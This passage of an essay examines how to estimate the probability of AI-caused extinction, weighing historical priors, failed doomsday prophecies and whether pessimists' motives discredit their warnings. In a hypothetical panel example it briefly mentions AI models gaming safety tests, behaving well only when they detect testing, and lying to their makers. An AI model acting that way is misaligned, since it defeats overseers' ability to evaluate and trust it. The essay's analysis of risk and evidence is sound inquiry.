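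He thinks some arguments about superintelligence resemble late medieval theology. He compares the fear of a misaligned AI to theologians' worry about an all-powerful God whom no human idea of goodness could bind. He also thinks the hope that an aligned AI would answer every question and end all disagreement is like the hope for the Christian millennium, a long age of happiness on earth. He suspects he stretched his own ideas in the same way at the end of his book.

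Moynihan bases his account of how this happens on a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a disguised form of Christian hope, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a real idea with its own origins, but that Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to the meaning of history. When people stopped accepting the religious answer, they stretched the idea of progress to provide one. Moynihan thinks people may be doing the same with the idea of extinction. The idea can be sound, and the danger real, even if people expect too much of it.

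He also notes that opponents of the climate movement accuse its scientists of practising a secular religion. That accusation has no bearing on how much carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Similarly, a LessWrong commenter agreed that the AI-risk movement resembled a religion, and said they sometimes called it a "robot cult", but considered this a separate question from whether AI could cause extinction. The commenter added that people can spend vast sums promoting either true or false ideas.

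Religious habits of thought could still distort an estimate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that people were fitting AI into a familiar messiah story and neglecting more complicated futures in which no single machine takes over. Suppose someone would, on reflection, put the chance of extinction at 30%, utopia at 30% and something messy in between at 40%. If they are used to stories that end in either salvation or doom, they may forget the messy futures and divide the 100% equally between the other two. Their p(doom) would rise from 30% to 50%, even though they had learned nothing new about AI and had no wish to be frightened.

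## Do failed doomsdays and the length of history make present alarm improbable?

In his 2024 essay, deBoer also argues against alarm without mentioning anyone's motives. He estimates that our species is about 250,000 years old, and supposes that it will last another 50,000 and that the historian Harari will live to 100. He then asks how likely those 100 years are to overlap with the most important period in the full 300,000.

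DeBoer prints the answer as .33%, but Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that it should be 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. The error makes deBoer's case look ten times weaker than it is on his own assumptions. DeBoer accepts that someone could live in a special time, but thinks the claim needs extraordinary evidence, especially since people naturally overrate their own era.

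A figure like 1 in 3,000 is a prior, the probability to start from before looking at the details of a case. One of deBoer's readers compared his argument to telling an airline passenger whose plane has just lost a wing that only about one flight in ten million crashes. In this comparison, the loss of the wing stands for the invention of nuclear weapons.

### Years, people and inventions

Alexander's main objection is that deBoer counts the wrong thing. Counting years works for asteroids, because one is as likely to strike in any century as in any other. But nobody could have built a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC. Alexander thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and deBoer was already alive. (He allows that the Cuban missile crisis may have been worse.)

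For some events it makes more sense to count people. The greatest playwright in history, for example, is more likely to live in a century with more people. By deBoer's own figure, about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance that the greatest playwright is among them is about 7%.

For inventions and their consequences, Alexander would count technological progress, which is harder to measure. The world economy produced about $40 trillion a year in constant dollars when deBoer was born and about $120 trillion by 2024, so by this measure two-thirds of all economic growth has happened during his life. Alexander thinks this exaggerates recent progress, because raising a farm's yield from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100 with a new tractor.

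Alexander therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of the economy counts equally. This lowers the share of all progress that occurred during deBoer's lifetime to about 20%. Productivity figures, which reflect the slowdown since the mid-20th century that deBoer emphasises, lower it to about 15%. Alexander uses this as the prior chance that the greatest single advance so far came during deBoer's lifetime.

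These shares are rough. Tripling the economy is about 1.6 doublings, so a share of 20% implies only about eight doublings in human history. If there have been sixteen, the share is 10%. Alexander also estimated the productivity shares by eye. But even if the true figure were 5%, it would be 150 times deBoer's.

Alexander gets from past inventions to a future upheaval by borrowing the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes. If each had a 15% chance of falling within a given lifetime, the chance of getting one is about 30% (strictly, 28% for at least one). The estimate assumes that such changes will keep coming at the same rate as technology advances. It also isn't a p(doom), since a change on that scale could make nearly everyone better off.

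Alexander goes back to counting people when he considers an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their own lifetime. He compares this to the chance of being born in North America, which is low but not absurd.

If this is the last generation, the 7% measures how surprised we should be to find ourselves in it, but we can't infer from it whether this is the last generation. Suppose a novel comes out in instalments, and the latest one makes up 7% of the pages so far. If the author stops there, the final instalment will be 7% of the book, but you can't use that figure to work out whether the author will write another.

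Alexander partly concedes this. He doesn't think 7% is the overall chance of an apocalypse in our lifetime, because humanity might last for millions of years, and he isn't sure how to calculate that chance. Even so, he suggests "maybe 7%" at the end of his post, adding in a note that it may be unfair to treat this as his central estimate instead of a minimum. His argument shows only that an apocalypse in our lifetime wouldn't be an incredible coincidence, which doesn't support 7% as either a central estimate or a minimum.

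DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, replies that ordinary times are by definition more common than extraordinary ones. He says that by Alexander's method, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their times were special. He also argues that progress has slowed too much to expect it to accelerate forever. In the 1910s, about 15% of American babies died in their first year, compared with 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010. Someone transported from 1910 to 1960 would find electricity and plumbing in almost every American home, but someone going from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of familiar things.

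The slowdown is a good reply to people who extend a rising curve forever, but a weaker one to Alexander, whose 15% already takes it into account. The earlier generations are also an awkward example for deBoer, because he thinks the century from about 1870 to 1970 transformed human life. An American born in 1870 who believed she was living in extraordinary times would have been right, even though deBoer's principle implies odds of about 3,000 to 1 against it.

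DeBoer has since proposed a better test, in which events could prove him wrong. He offered to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029, as measured by such things as unemployment, wages and GDP (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). But a normal economy in 2029 would be little evidence against someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% by 2100.

### The hinge of history

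In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill makes a more careful argument that also takes account of people who haven't been born yet. He examines the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that the present age is the most important in human history. MacAskill asks whether people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live, where influence means how much good someone can expect to do with a given amount of resources. If 100 trillion people are still to come, and you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of being among that million is 1 in 100 million.

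People rightly believe some very unlikely things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet you should believe the order you see when someone deals the cards. But if they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks it is similarly "fishy" to conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, because bad reasoning is a plausible alternative explanation for that conclusion. He also suspects himself, because he wants the world to do more about extinction risk. It would suit him if other people thought the risk was high, and this may lead him to overstate it.

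MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would need to be. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 is conventionally called "decisive". He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence so much stronger than this.

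An earlier version, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), estimates how much false alarms weaken the evidence. Suppose people had convincing but mistaken reasons to think they were at the hinge of history in only one of the past 100 centuries. MacAskill considers this a conservative assumption, given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars. Convincing reasons would then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise the prior he used in that post from 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. After also considering some ways the present is unusual, he put the probability at 0.1% to 1%, a range he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

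The later paper gives an example from ancient China, where Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill uses this to show how easily people overrate what is in front of them. It's an odd example, since the ruler did go on to unify China.

MacAskill thinks the speed of current economic growth is the best argument against his own view. Growth of even 2% a year can't last 10,000 years, because the economy would then be producing 10 billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and people are more likely to invent a decisive technology while they are inventing quickly. He accepts that this makes the next few thousand years unusual, but says it doesn't single out this century.

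Even if MacAskill is right, his argument doesn't make extinction unlikely. His tiny prior that we are unusually important depends on trillions of people living after us, and they won't if AI kills everyone in 2040. His argument counts against believing both that our choices about AI are decisive and that a vast future will follow if we choose well, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom do. But someone who simply expects AI to kill everyone isn't claiming to be unusually important among trillions of people, because she doesn't expect those people to exist.

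The same reasoning might raise the estimated risk. If humanity ends this century after 110 billion people have lived, the 8 billion alive now would be about 7% of the total, so it wouldn't be very surprising to find oneself at the decisive moment. If another 100 trillion people are to come, those 8 billion would be only about 0.008% of the total. Finding oneself at what looks like the decisive moment is then about 900 times more likely if the end is near. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines an argument of this kind, though he thinks there is a way to avoid its conclusion. Critics who use the number of future people to reassure pessimists need to explain why it isn't a reason for more alarm.

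### Where should the estimate start?

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied to MacAskill in the comments on the 2019 post. Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI, so he has a pessimistic view to defend. He argued that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his prior, and that the prior was wrong. An early extinction rules out a later one, so Ord thinks earlier centuries should get a larger share of the probability than later ones.

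He illustrated this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event could have happened in any of *n* past periods but never did, and you know nothing else about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such a decisive event, so the rule puts the chance of one this century at about 1 in 2,000.

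Ord also thinks counting people is better than counting years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treats the coming century as about a twentieth of human history, which raises the chance to about 5%. A variant of Laplace's rule gives 2.5%. Both figures cover any event that fixes humanity's future, good or bad, so the chance of extinction by AI must be smaller.

MacAskill objected that the rule would have given the first human being a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. He added that its result depends on when one starts counting. The chance for this century is about 1% if one counts centuries from the beginning of farming, about 10,000 years ago, and over 20% if one counts from the Industrial Revolution.

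Ord answered that he would use the rule mainly for events that can't happen later if they happen now, which isn't true of being strong. To deal with the starting date, he suggested first deciding how long one would have to wait for a 50% chance of the event. That is sensible, but people who disagree about AI can each put their disagreement into the starting assumption. Ord's best objection was that MacAskill's method implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century, because it assumes that humanity will last a very long time.

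Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of the arguments MacAskill gives in his paper and finds his definition of influence ambiguous. The starting figures vary enormously, partly because they answer different questions:

| What is counted | Probability | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Years (deBoer, corrected) | 0.033% | The most important moment in history falls within a given 100-year life |
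| People so far (Alexander) | 7% | A person belongs to the last generation, if humanity ends now |
| Technological progress (Alexander) | 15% | The greatest advance so far came in deBoer's lifetime |
| Technological progress (Alexander) | 30% | A change as large as the Industrial Revolution comes in one lifetime |
| Past and future people (MacAskill) | 0.000001% | A person is among the million most influential ever, if 100 trillion are still to come |
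| People so far, using Laplace's rule (Ord) | 2.5–5% | An event that fixes humanity's future happens this century |

None of these is the probability that AI will cause extinction, and evidence can quickly overwhelm any of them. Alexander gives the example of a baby with a 0.05% prior chance of being born in Los Angeles. If the baby looks out of the window and sees the Hollywood sign, that figure no longer matters. Pessimists and their critics disagree about whether any evidence about AI is that clear, and the length of history can't settle their disagreement.

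### Who could record a correct prediction of extinction?

Another argument from history is based on failed prophecies. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If 200 such predictions have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

This argument treats the failed prophecies as a reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares a new case to estimate its probability. But that set can never include a correct prediction of extinction. If a preacher had correctly announced that everyone would die in 1844, nobody would be alive now to record it. A post called *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore says that, for all we know, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job". Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named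 this problem in *Anthropic shadow* (2010), which argues that we probably underestimate risks such as asteroids because we can only look back on a history that we survived.

The survivor problem doesn't explain every failed prophecy on the list. Many promised that Christ would return or that believers would be rescued, and believers would have been there to see these events.

It also doesn't make the record worthless as evidence about extinction. Imagine 1,000 safe worlds, where each new danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and 1,000 dangerous worlds, where the chance is 50%. After ten dangers, about 904 safe worlds still have people in them, but only about one dangerous world does. All the survivors see an unbroken record of false alarms, and almost all of these survivors live in safe worlds, so they are right to take some comfort from the record.

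A commenter on the post made a similar point about coin tosses. The post's author replied that people can't observe their own extinction, whereas someone tossing a coin can observe either result. But a man who survives ten rounds of Russian roulette also couldn't have observed losing, and he should still suspect that the gun isn't loaded. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also argues that our inability to observe past extinctions doesn't bias the estimates we draw from history.

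So the record is evidence that the world was fairly safe from the dangers it faced in the past. Like the man with the revolver, who has learned something about that gun but little about a different one, we can infer little from the record about the danger from AI, which didn't exist for almost all of that time.

### Nuclear war, ozone and coffee

Scientific warnings are a better comparison than religious ones, because they describe physical causes that other people can check. Ben Landau-Taylor lists many of them in Palladium. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. Civilisation has survived so far, and Landau-Taylor concludes that people want stories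 about technological doom much more often than technology can cause it.

If all seven of these scientific alarms count as failures, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 9 chance of coming true, or about 11%. That is as high as a pessimist's estimate of AI doom, whereas starting from the religious list gives 0.5%. I wouldn't trust either figure. With only seven cases, the 11% depends heavily on the rule's assumption that the chance was 50% before there was any record.

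It is also hard to say which of the seven failed. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with today's arsenals, so the claim that one would end civilisation is untested. Landau-Taylor thinks the nuclear winter models are poor, partly because smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than they predicted. That is a reason to doubt a particular model, but counting alarms would not have revealed it. Warming is still under way, and Landau-Taylor himself expects it to cause moderate problems unless someone finds a way to stop it.

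Pollution and ozone loss are different again, because people acted on the warnings. Industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and installed equipment to clean up its waste. It would be a mistake to count those warnings as false alarms, since they led people to reduce the harm. Similarly, William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world would run short of fertiliser, and chemists then found a way to make it from the nitrogen in the air.

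Pessimists could excuse any failed prediction by saying that warnings prevented the disaster. That defence is fair only if they can show what people changed and how the change removed the danger, as they can for ozone. If AI turns out to be harmless even though people ignored the warnings, pessimists won't have that defence.

Past alarms are also a better argument against Yampolskiy's 99.9% than against Bengio's 20%. Suppose someone had given each of the seven dangers an independent 20% chance of destroying civilisation. They would have put the chance of surviving all seven at about 21%, so survival wouldn't discredit them. Someone who had given each danger a 90% chance would have put the chance of surviving them all at one in ten million.

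In another post from 2024, Alexander attacks a looser version of the argument, which says that because people once worried about something harmless, such as coffee, AI must be harmless too. He replies that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. Warnings of mass death have also come true, and he cites the Second World War and AIDS. Survivors can check whether warnings of such disasters were right, as they could for the catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, in which a tenth of humanity dies.

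Alexander says that anyone who wants to use false alarms as evidence against AI risk needs to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, but nobody seems to have counted either. *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people working on AI safety for a collection of past predictions of technological doom and never finding one. MacAskill lists bicycles, trains and horse manure among the things people once feared too much, but he calls his examples anecdotes and would like someone to study the question properly.

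Deciding what counts as a false alarm would be difficult too. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 argues that several warnings people now laugh at were correct. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise the French Revolution. One reader objected that a few partly correct warnings don't make up for many more wrong ones. Another answered that predictions of the Rapture and predictions of moral decline hardly belong in the same count.

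Landau-Taylor finds a recurring error in the record of failed predictions, which is more useful than a percentage. He says that predictions of technological doom usually begin with a sound argument that a disaster is possible, then jump without justification to the claim that it will happen soon. He thinks forecasts about AI make the same jump, and that elaborate calculations often conceal it. A reader who remembers the earlier cases will know to check that step first. But he also says that each prediction deserves an assessment on its technical merits, so he doesn't think the record can replace that assessment.

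### Does sounding like a prophecy make a warning less credible?

Some critics think past failed prophecies of doom are a reason to doubt present alarm about AI. Ryan Briggs, replying to the post about failed apocalypses, called the match between AI risk and prophecies of a messiah "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies made the argument in more detail on the Effective Altruism Forum, comparing AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists. The student argued that climate scientists have earned trust because all 17 climate models in one review correctly predicted warming, and 10 of them also got the rate right. The student thought people should trust AI researchers less because they had no such record, had overpromised since the 1950s, and made predictions that resembled religious ones.

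A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that researchers have compared environmentalism to religious sects too, so by the same reasoning we should discount climate warnings. The student answered that the parallels with AI were much closer. Another commenter pointed out that recent forecasts had often underestimated AI, which weakens the charge of overpromising. AI had beaten a champion at the board game Go and improved on technical tests faster than forecasters expected.

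How much the resemblance matters depends on how often true and false warnings sound like prophecies, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose you would put the risk at 20% before considering the resemblance. If 90% of false warnings and only 10% of true ones sound like prophecies, the resemblance should lower your estimate to about 3%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, your estimate should fall only to about 14%.

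Briggs himself pointed out a reason why they might be close together. Jason Wagner had suggested that the danger from AI could be real but so strange that nobody knows how to explain it, and that people therefore fall back on stories they already know. In a culture familiar with the Book of Revelation, even a correct warning about the end of the world would probably sound a bit like Revelation.

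## If a motive is real, what does it show about the estimate?

Suppose Petra's diary proves a critic's claim that her need for a purpose raised her p(doom) from 15% to 40%. The critic was right about her motive, but he hasn't learned anything about AI.

Someone who concludes that AI is safe just because people who give high risk estimates have a motive commits the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of its source. A council would make the same mistake if it ignored complaints about a new bus timetable because they all came from property developers, since the buses could still be badly timed.

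In the 1940s the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what caused their error. In his story, the habit's founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel concluded that he would never need to refute anybody.

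Lewis compared this with checking a bank balance. If a man does his accounts and finds that he is rich, he may be thinking wishfully, but the way to find out is to check his arithmetic, not study his psychology. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. Lewis also warned that both sides of a dispute can cite the other's motives instead of checking its reasoning. A pessimist who says that critics are simply in denial is doing this too.

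Alexander followed Lewis's advice when he checked deBoer's division. Anyone who had tried to guess the mistake from deBoer's motives would have guessed wrong, because the mistake weakened deBoer's own case.

But a bank balance is easy to check, since anyone with the figures can add them up. Most people who hear Petra say 40% couldn't reconstruct how she got there, so they have to decide how far to trust her. Lewis's rule gives them little help with that. It is reasonable for them to ask what she stands to gain, as they might ask of a witness.

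### When does the cause of a belief count against it?

Every belief has a cause, so telling someone "you just believe that because..." isn't yet a criticism. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. A remark like "Hubinger thinks AI is dangerous because he works at Anthropic" could mean that he wants his job to matter, or that his job shows him how AI models misbehave, which would be a reason to listen to him.

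Some causes do undermine a belief. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane calls this process "off track" because the coin has no connection with the truth. He says that motives such as self-interest and vanity are often off track too. A doting mother, for example, admires what her son does but would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite.

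A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it had no connection with whether it is true. In Kahane's version, the two premises are that a certain process explains why a person holds the belief and that this process doesn't track the truth. If both are true, the person isn't justified in keeping the belief once she learns this.

Critics tend to underestimate how hard it is to establish that a process explains a belief. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane points out that the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reasons to believe. Or Marx might have got the belief from the disease and then looked for reasons, some of which turned out to be good. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician,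 but that is no objection to relativity. The debunking works only if a cause that doesn't track the truth explains the belief and leaves no role for causes that do.

This condition suits beliefs that people either hold or don't. P(doom) is a matter of degree, so a motive can account for just part of it. If Petra's diary shows that her need for a purpose added 25 percentage points to the 15% she would otherwise have estimated, the critic has debunked those 25 points and should still take the 15% seriously.

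Kahane is mainly interested in ethics, where he thinks debunking matters most once people have run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. Similarly, two people can agree about every argument and experiment on AI risk and still have to decide whether their overall p(doom) feels like 10% or 50%. Elmore's 60% was openly a feeling of this kind. A motive can influence such a feeling more easily than it can influence an argument with visible steps.

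A successful debunking shows that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false. There may be an equally good debunking of the people who deny it. So even if Petra's estimate of 40% is unjustified, it doesn't follow that anyone is justified in estimating 2%.

### Does the charge against pessimists meet the conditions?

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks when it is reasonable to discount what an opponent says on the grounds that they are biased. He considers four ways of reaching that conclusion.

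One way to argue that people who disagree with you are biased is to reason that you are right, so they are wrong, and since they are as clever and well informed as you are, bias must explain their mistake. This is a form of Bulverism and, as Ballantyne says, anyone could use it to dismiss anyone else.

Another way to show bias is to point to evidence so strong that only bias could explain why someone rejects it. This works against clever members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen the photographs from space. DeBoer did something similar when he argued that language models couldn't reason and looked for an emotional cause of people's excitement about them. But nobody has evidence for or against an AI catastrophe that is anywhere near as conclusive as those photographs.

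Ballantyne is sceptical when people claim to know that they are unbiased and conclude that the bias must be on the other side. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inwards, which usually doesn't reveal a bias.

He compares this to a shortage of oxygen, which ruins a pilot's judgement while everything still seems fine to the pilot. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied the effect by shutting themselves in a steel chamber and pumping out air. Two of them meant to stay for an hour at very low pressure. When the people outside saw that they were blue and shaking and let the air back in, someone inside wrote indignantly in the notes that "some bastard has turned tap".

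The most promising way to show that a judgement is biased is to identify something known to distort judgements of that kind. Ballantyne borrows an example about a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, the man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is right. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained not to favour his own students, you can't be so sure that he is biased.

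To discount an opinion in this way, you need good reason to think that:

- the factor really does bias judgements of this kind
- it applies to this person
- nothing counteracts it, and you have looked properly for anything that might
- it doesn't apply equally to you.

Parents are known to overrate their children, but no one has shown that people who want a purpose, an audience or the respect of their friends give higher estimates of AI risk. The psychological research on those needs measured other things. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. The wish to be a good person might raise Petra's estimate, but it made Gowers avoid the subject for years.

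It is also hard to tell who has such a motive. Critics mostly infer it from what pessimists write, and Ballantyne describes research suggesting that people are bad at this. They sometimes overestimate how biased others are, and they explain other people's behaviour too much by character and too little by circumstances. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought self-interest had influenced it more than those who agreed with it did. So a critic who thinks pessimists are wrong will probably also think they are vain, whether or not they are.

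Critics seldom look for anything that might counteract the motive. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is one candidate, at least for his predictions about what AI will be able to do. Members of LessWrong have studied bias since the forum began, but knowing about bias is a weaker candidate. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke were pessimistic about people's ability to correct their own biases, and Ballantyne notes that they extended this pessimism to trained psychologists who know the research. People are commonly advised to argue against their own first judgement, but even this can backfire and leave them more convinced that they were right.

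As for the last condition, critics also have reputations and hopes at stake. If those distort their judgements about AI just as much, the argument will, as Ballantyne puts it, "explode in our hands", because critics will have as much reason to doubt their own judgements.

The wish to save the world is also hard to call an off-track motive because it gives people a strong reason to find out which dangers are real. Aksel's father gets what he wants if Aksel wins, deservedly or not, but someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing by working on an imaginary one. Someone who wants to *feel* like a rescuer is more like Aksel's father, because the feeling is just as good if the danger is imaginary. A critic has to show that pessimists want the feeling more than the result, which is difficult because the two motives look very similar from outside.

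The charge therefore fails as a general claim about pessimists, at least on present evidence. It is stronger against someone like Elmore, who reported her own bias, though she attributed it to fear, not to a reward.

### What is the listener relying on?

How much a motive matters also depends on what the person is offering. Suppose Petra makes three remarks on a panel.

Petra first argues that if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes a set of safety tests, the model may end up good at passing those tests but no safer than before. A listener can examine this argument without knowing who made it. Petra's motive is a reason to check the steps carefully, but once someone has checked them, it no longer matters why she made the argument.

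Then she reports, as evidence, that she has seen a model behave well when it could tell it was being tested and badly when it couldn't. Now listeners have to trust that she saw this, described it fairly, and didn't leave out nine other models that behaved well throughout. A motive could affect any of these, most easily the last, because she could leave out those models without saying anything false. But other researchers can repeat the test, so nobody has to rely on her word for long.

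Finally, the chairman asks for her p(doom), and she says 40%. That number depends on dozens of small judgements about how fast AI will improve, how well governments will react and which historical cases are relevant. Her need for a purpose could have biased any of them, and the audience can't see them. If the number is all they have, her motives matter a great deal.

How much an argument tells a listener depends on whether they can follow it. Petra's point about safety tests needs no technical knowledge, but some arguments about AI take months of study to assess. If Petra gives one of those, a listener who can't follow it learns only that Petra thinks a good argument exists, which is closer to hearing a bare number. Much of the public heard Hubinger's view as "more than 10% within a decade", with little of the reasoning, so they had more cause than his colleagues to ask about his motives.

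Even a biased number can be useful. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is fine once you know about the error, but one stuck at 80 kilos is useless. Petra's 40% is like the first scale if she would have said 20% given more reassuring evidence, and like the second if she would have said 40% whatever the evidence. Nobody knows how much to subtract from a real pessimist's estimate.

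### How much should a listener discount a warning?

An example with invented numbers can show how a motive affects the strength of a warning as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, which is different from having a p(doom) of 10%. An expert then studies the question and either warns the public or doesn't. The expert has a 90% chance of warning if the risk is high and a 30% chance if it is low, since even careful people sometimes raise false alarms.

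In 1,000 hypothetical worlds like this, the risk is high in 100, and the expert warns in 90 of those. It is low in the other 900, and the expert warns in 270 of those. That makes 360 warnings, of which 90 are correct, so a listener who hears a warning should raise her probability from 10% to 25%.

Now give the expert a motive to see danger, which makes false alarms more common:

| Chance of a warning if the risk is low | Correct warnings | False alarms | Listener's probability after a warning |
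|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 70% | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the bottom row the expert is like the stuck scale, because she is equally likely to warn whether the risk is high or low. Her warning is worthless as evidence, so the listener's estimate stays at 10%. It would fall only if the expert were *more* likely to warn when the risk was low than when it was high, and neither vanity nor a need for grants would normally have that effect.

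A worthless warning should leave the listener's estimate at 10%, but it is easy to go lower by mistake. If an unbiased expert had looked into AI and given no warning, the listener should have dropped to about 1.6%, because the risk is high in only 10 of the 640 worlds without a warning. A critic who dismisses a warning as self-interested and concludes from this that AI is probably safe is treating the warning as if it were an unbiased expert's finding that AI is safe.

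Usually the listener doesn't know whether the expert is biased. Suppose she thinks the expert is equally likely to be the unbiased one in the top row or the hopeless one in the bottom row. After hearing a warning, her estimate should be about 14%, not 17.5%, the midpoint between 25% and 10%. The hopeless expert gives many more warnings, so hearing one raises her probability that the expert is hopeless from 50% to about 71%.

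Small discounts matter more as the number of warnings grows. Three independent warnings from unbiased experts would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 75%. If the experts have the milder motive in the middle row, three warnings raise it only to about 19%. If they also get their opinions from each other, the second and third warnings add even less.

This arithmetic takes the listener's 10% as given. If she formed it by studying AI for herself, the experts' motives don't affect it. But she may have started at about 3.6% and moved to 10% after a warning from an earlier expert she took to be unbiased. If she now learns that this expert was hopeless too, she should go back to 3.6%. A critic can therefore argue for a figure below 10% by showing that the listener's 10% depended on earlier warnings and that those particular warnings were biased. Even then, her estimate should fall no lower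 than it was before she heard them.

### What if every argument is sound?

Other people's motives can affect even a listener who can check arguments for herself. Motives can influence which arguments people think of, publish and repeat, and she can't check an argument that nobody has come up with.

Ballantyne mentions a version of this problem from the courts. A wise juror knows that attorneys find experts who help their side. The juror may have reason to discount such an expert's testimony even if the expert isn't biased, because the attorney wouldn't have called one who disagreed.

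Suppose there are 20 good points to make about whether the risk from AI is high, ten on each side. Each is independent of the others and changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The two sides cancel out, so a listener who began at 10% and knew all 20 would stay at 10%. But suppose most people who look into the question hope to find danger, and they discover nine of the ten alarming points and only three of the reassuring ones. The listener checks all 12, finds nothing wrong with them, and ends up at 56%.

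Nobody in this example lied, exaggerated or made a mistake, so the listener had no faulty argument to reject. The error came from the seven reassuring points and one alarming point that she never heard.

An imbalance like this could start with who stays in a field long enough to have ideas. Kahane cites a similar worry about philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any pleasant life you wanted, though none of it would be real. Philosophers generally think this refutes the view that pleasure is all that matters. But Tim Mulgan pointed out that many undergraduates find the thought experiment unconvincing, and that few of them become professional philosophers. So philosophers may agree partly because students who disagreed didn't stay in the subject.

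Someone who spends a month on the arguments for AI doom and finds them weak will rarely spend the next ten years improving the objections. This affects the quality of the arguments as well as their number. Bostrom wrote a book about the danger of superintelligence, and Cegłowski answered it with a talk. If the book is more thorough, that may be because Bostrom had more reason to spend years on the question.

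Publication can widen the gap. A team that catches a model lying to its makers has an exciting result to publish, while a team whose model behaves well may not write a paper at all. Readers then choose what to pass on. Even weak preferences can add up across these stages. If alarming points are 1.5 times as likely as reassuring ones to get through each of three stages (someone thinks of them, someone publishes them, others repeat them), they end up more than three times as common.

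A listener who suspects this can ask about the whole literature, as she did about the expert, how likely she would be to see nine good alarming arguments if the risk were low. If hundreds of people have searched for such arguments for 20 years, that may be quite likely, and the nine should raise her estimate less than their quality suggests. An alarming argument counts for more if it came from someone who was trying to show that AI was safe.

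She should be careful not to use this as an excuse to ignore anything she dislikes. Uneven searching matters when each argument moves the odds a little, as most arguments about AI do, but it wouldn't matter if one of them were decisive. When the physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether a test explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, what mattered was whether the calculation was right, whichever answer they had hoped for.

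A critic also has to show that people have searched harder for signs of danger than for signs of safety. For most of the history of AI, hardly anyone was looking for ways it could kill people. Many more were trying to make it work, and some of them had their own reasons not to look for dangers. The points nobody has found yet could therefore be alarming ones, in which case correcting for the uneven search would raise the listener's estimate.

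Courts let each side have an attorney, each as selective as the other in the opposite direction, so jurors don't have to guess what one attorney has left out. Open Philanthropy did something a little like this when it gave Wheaton his prize.

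## Do the same motives push builders, optimists and critics the other way?

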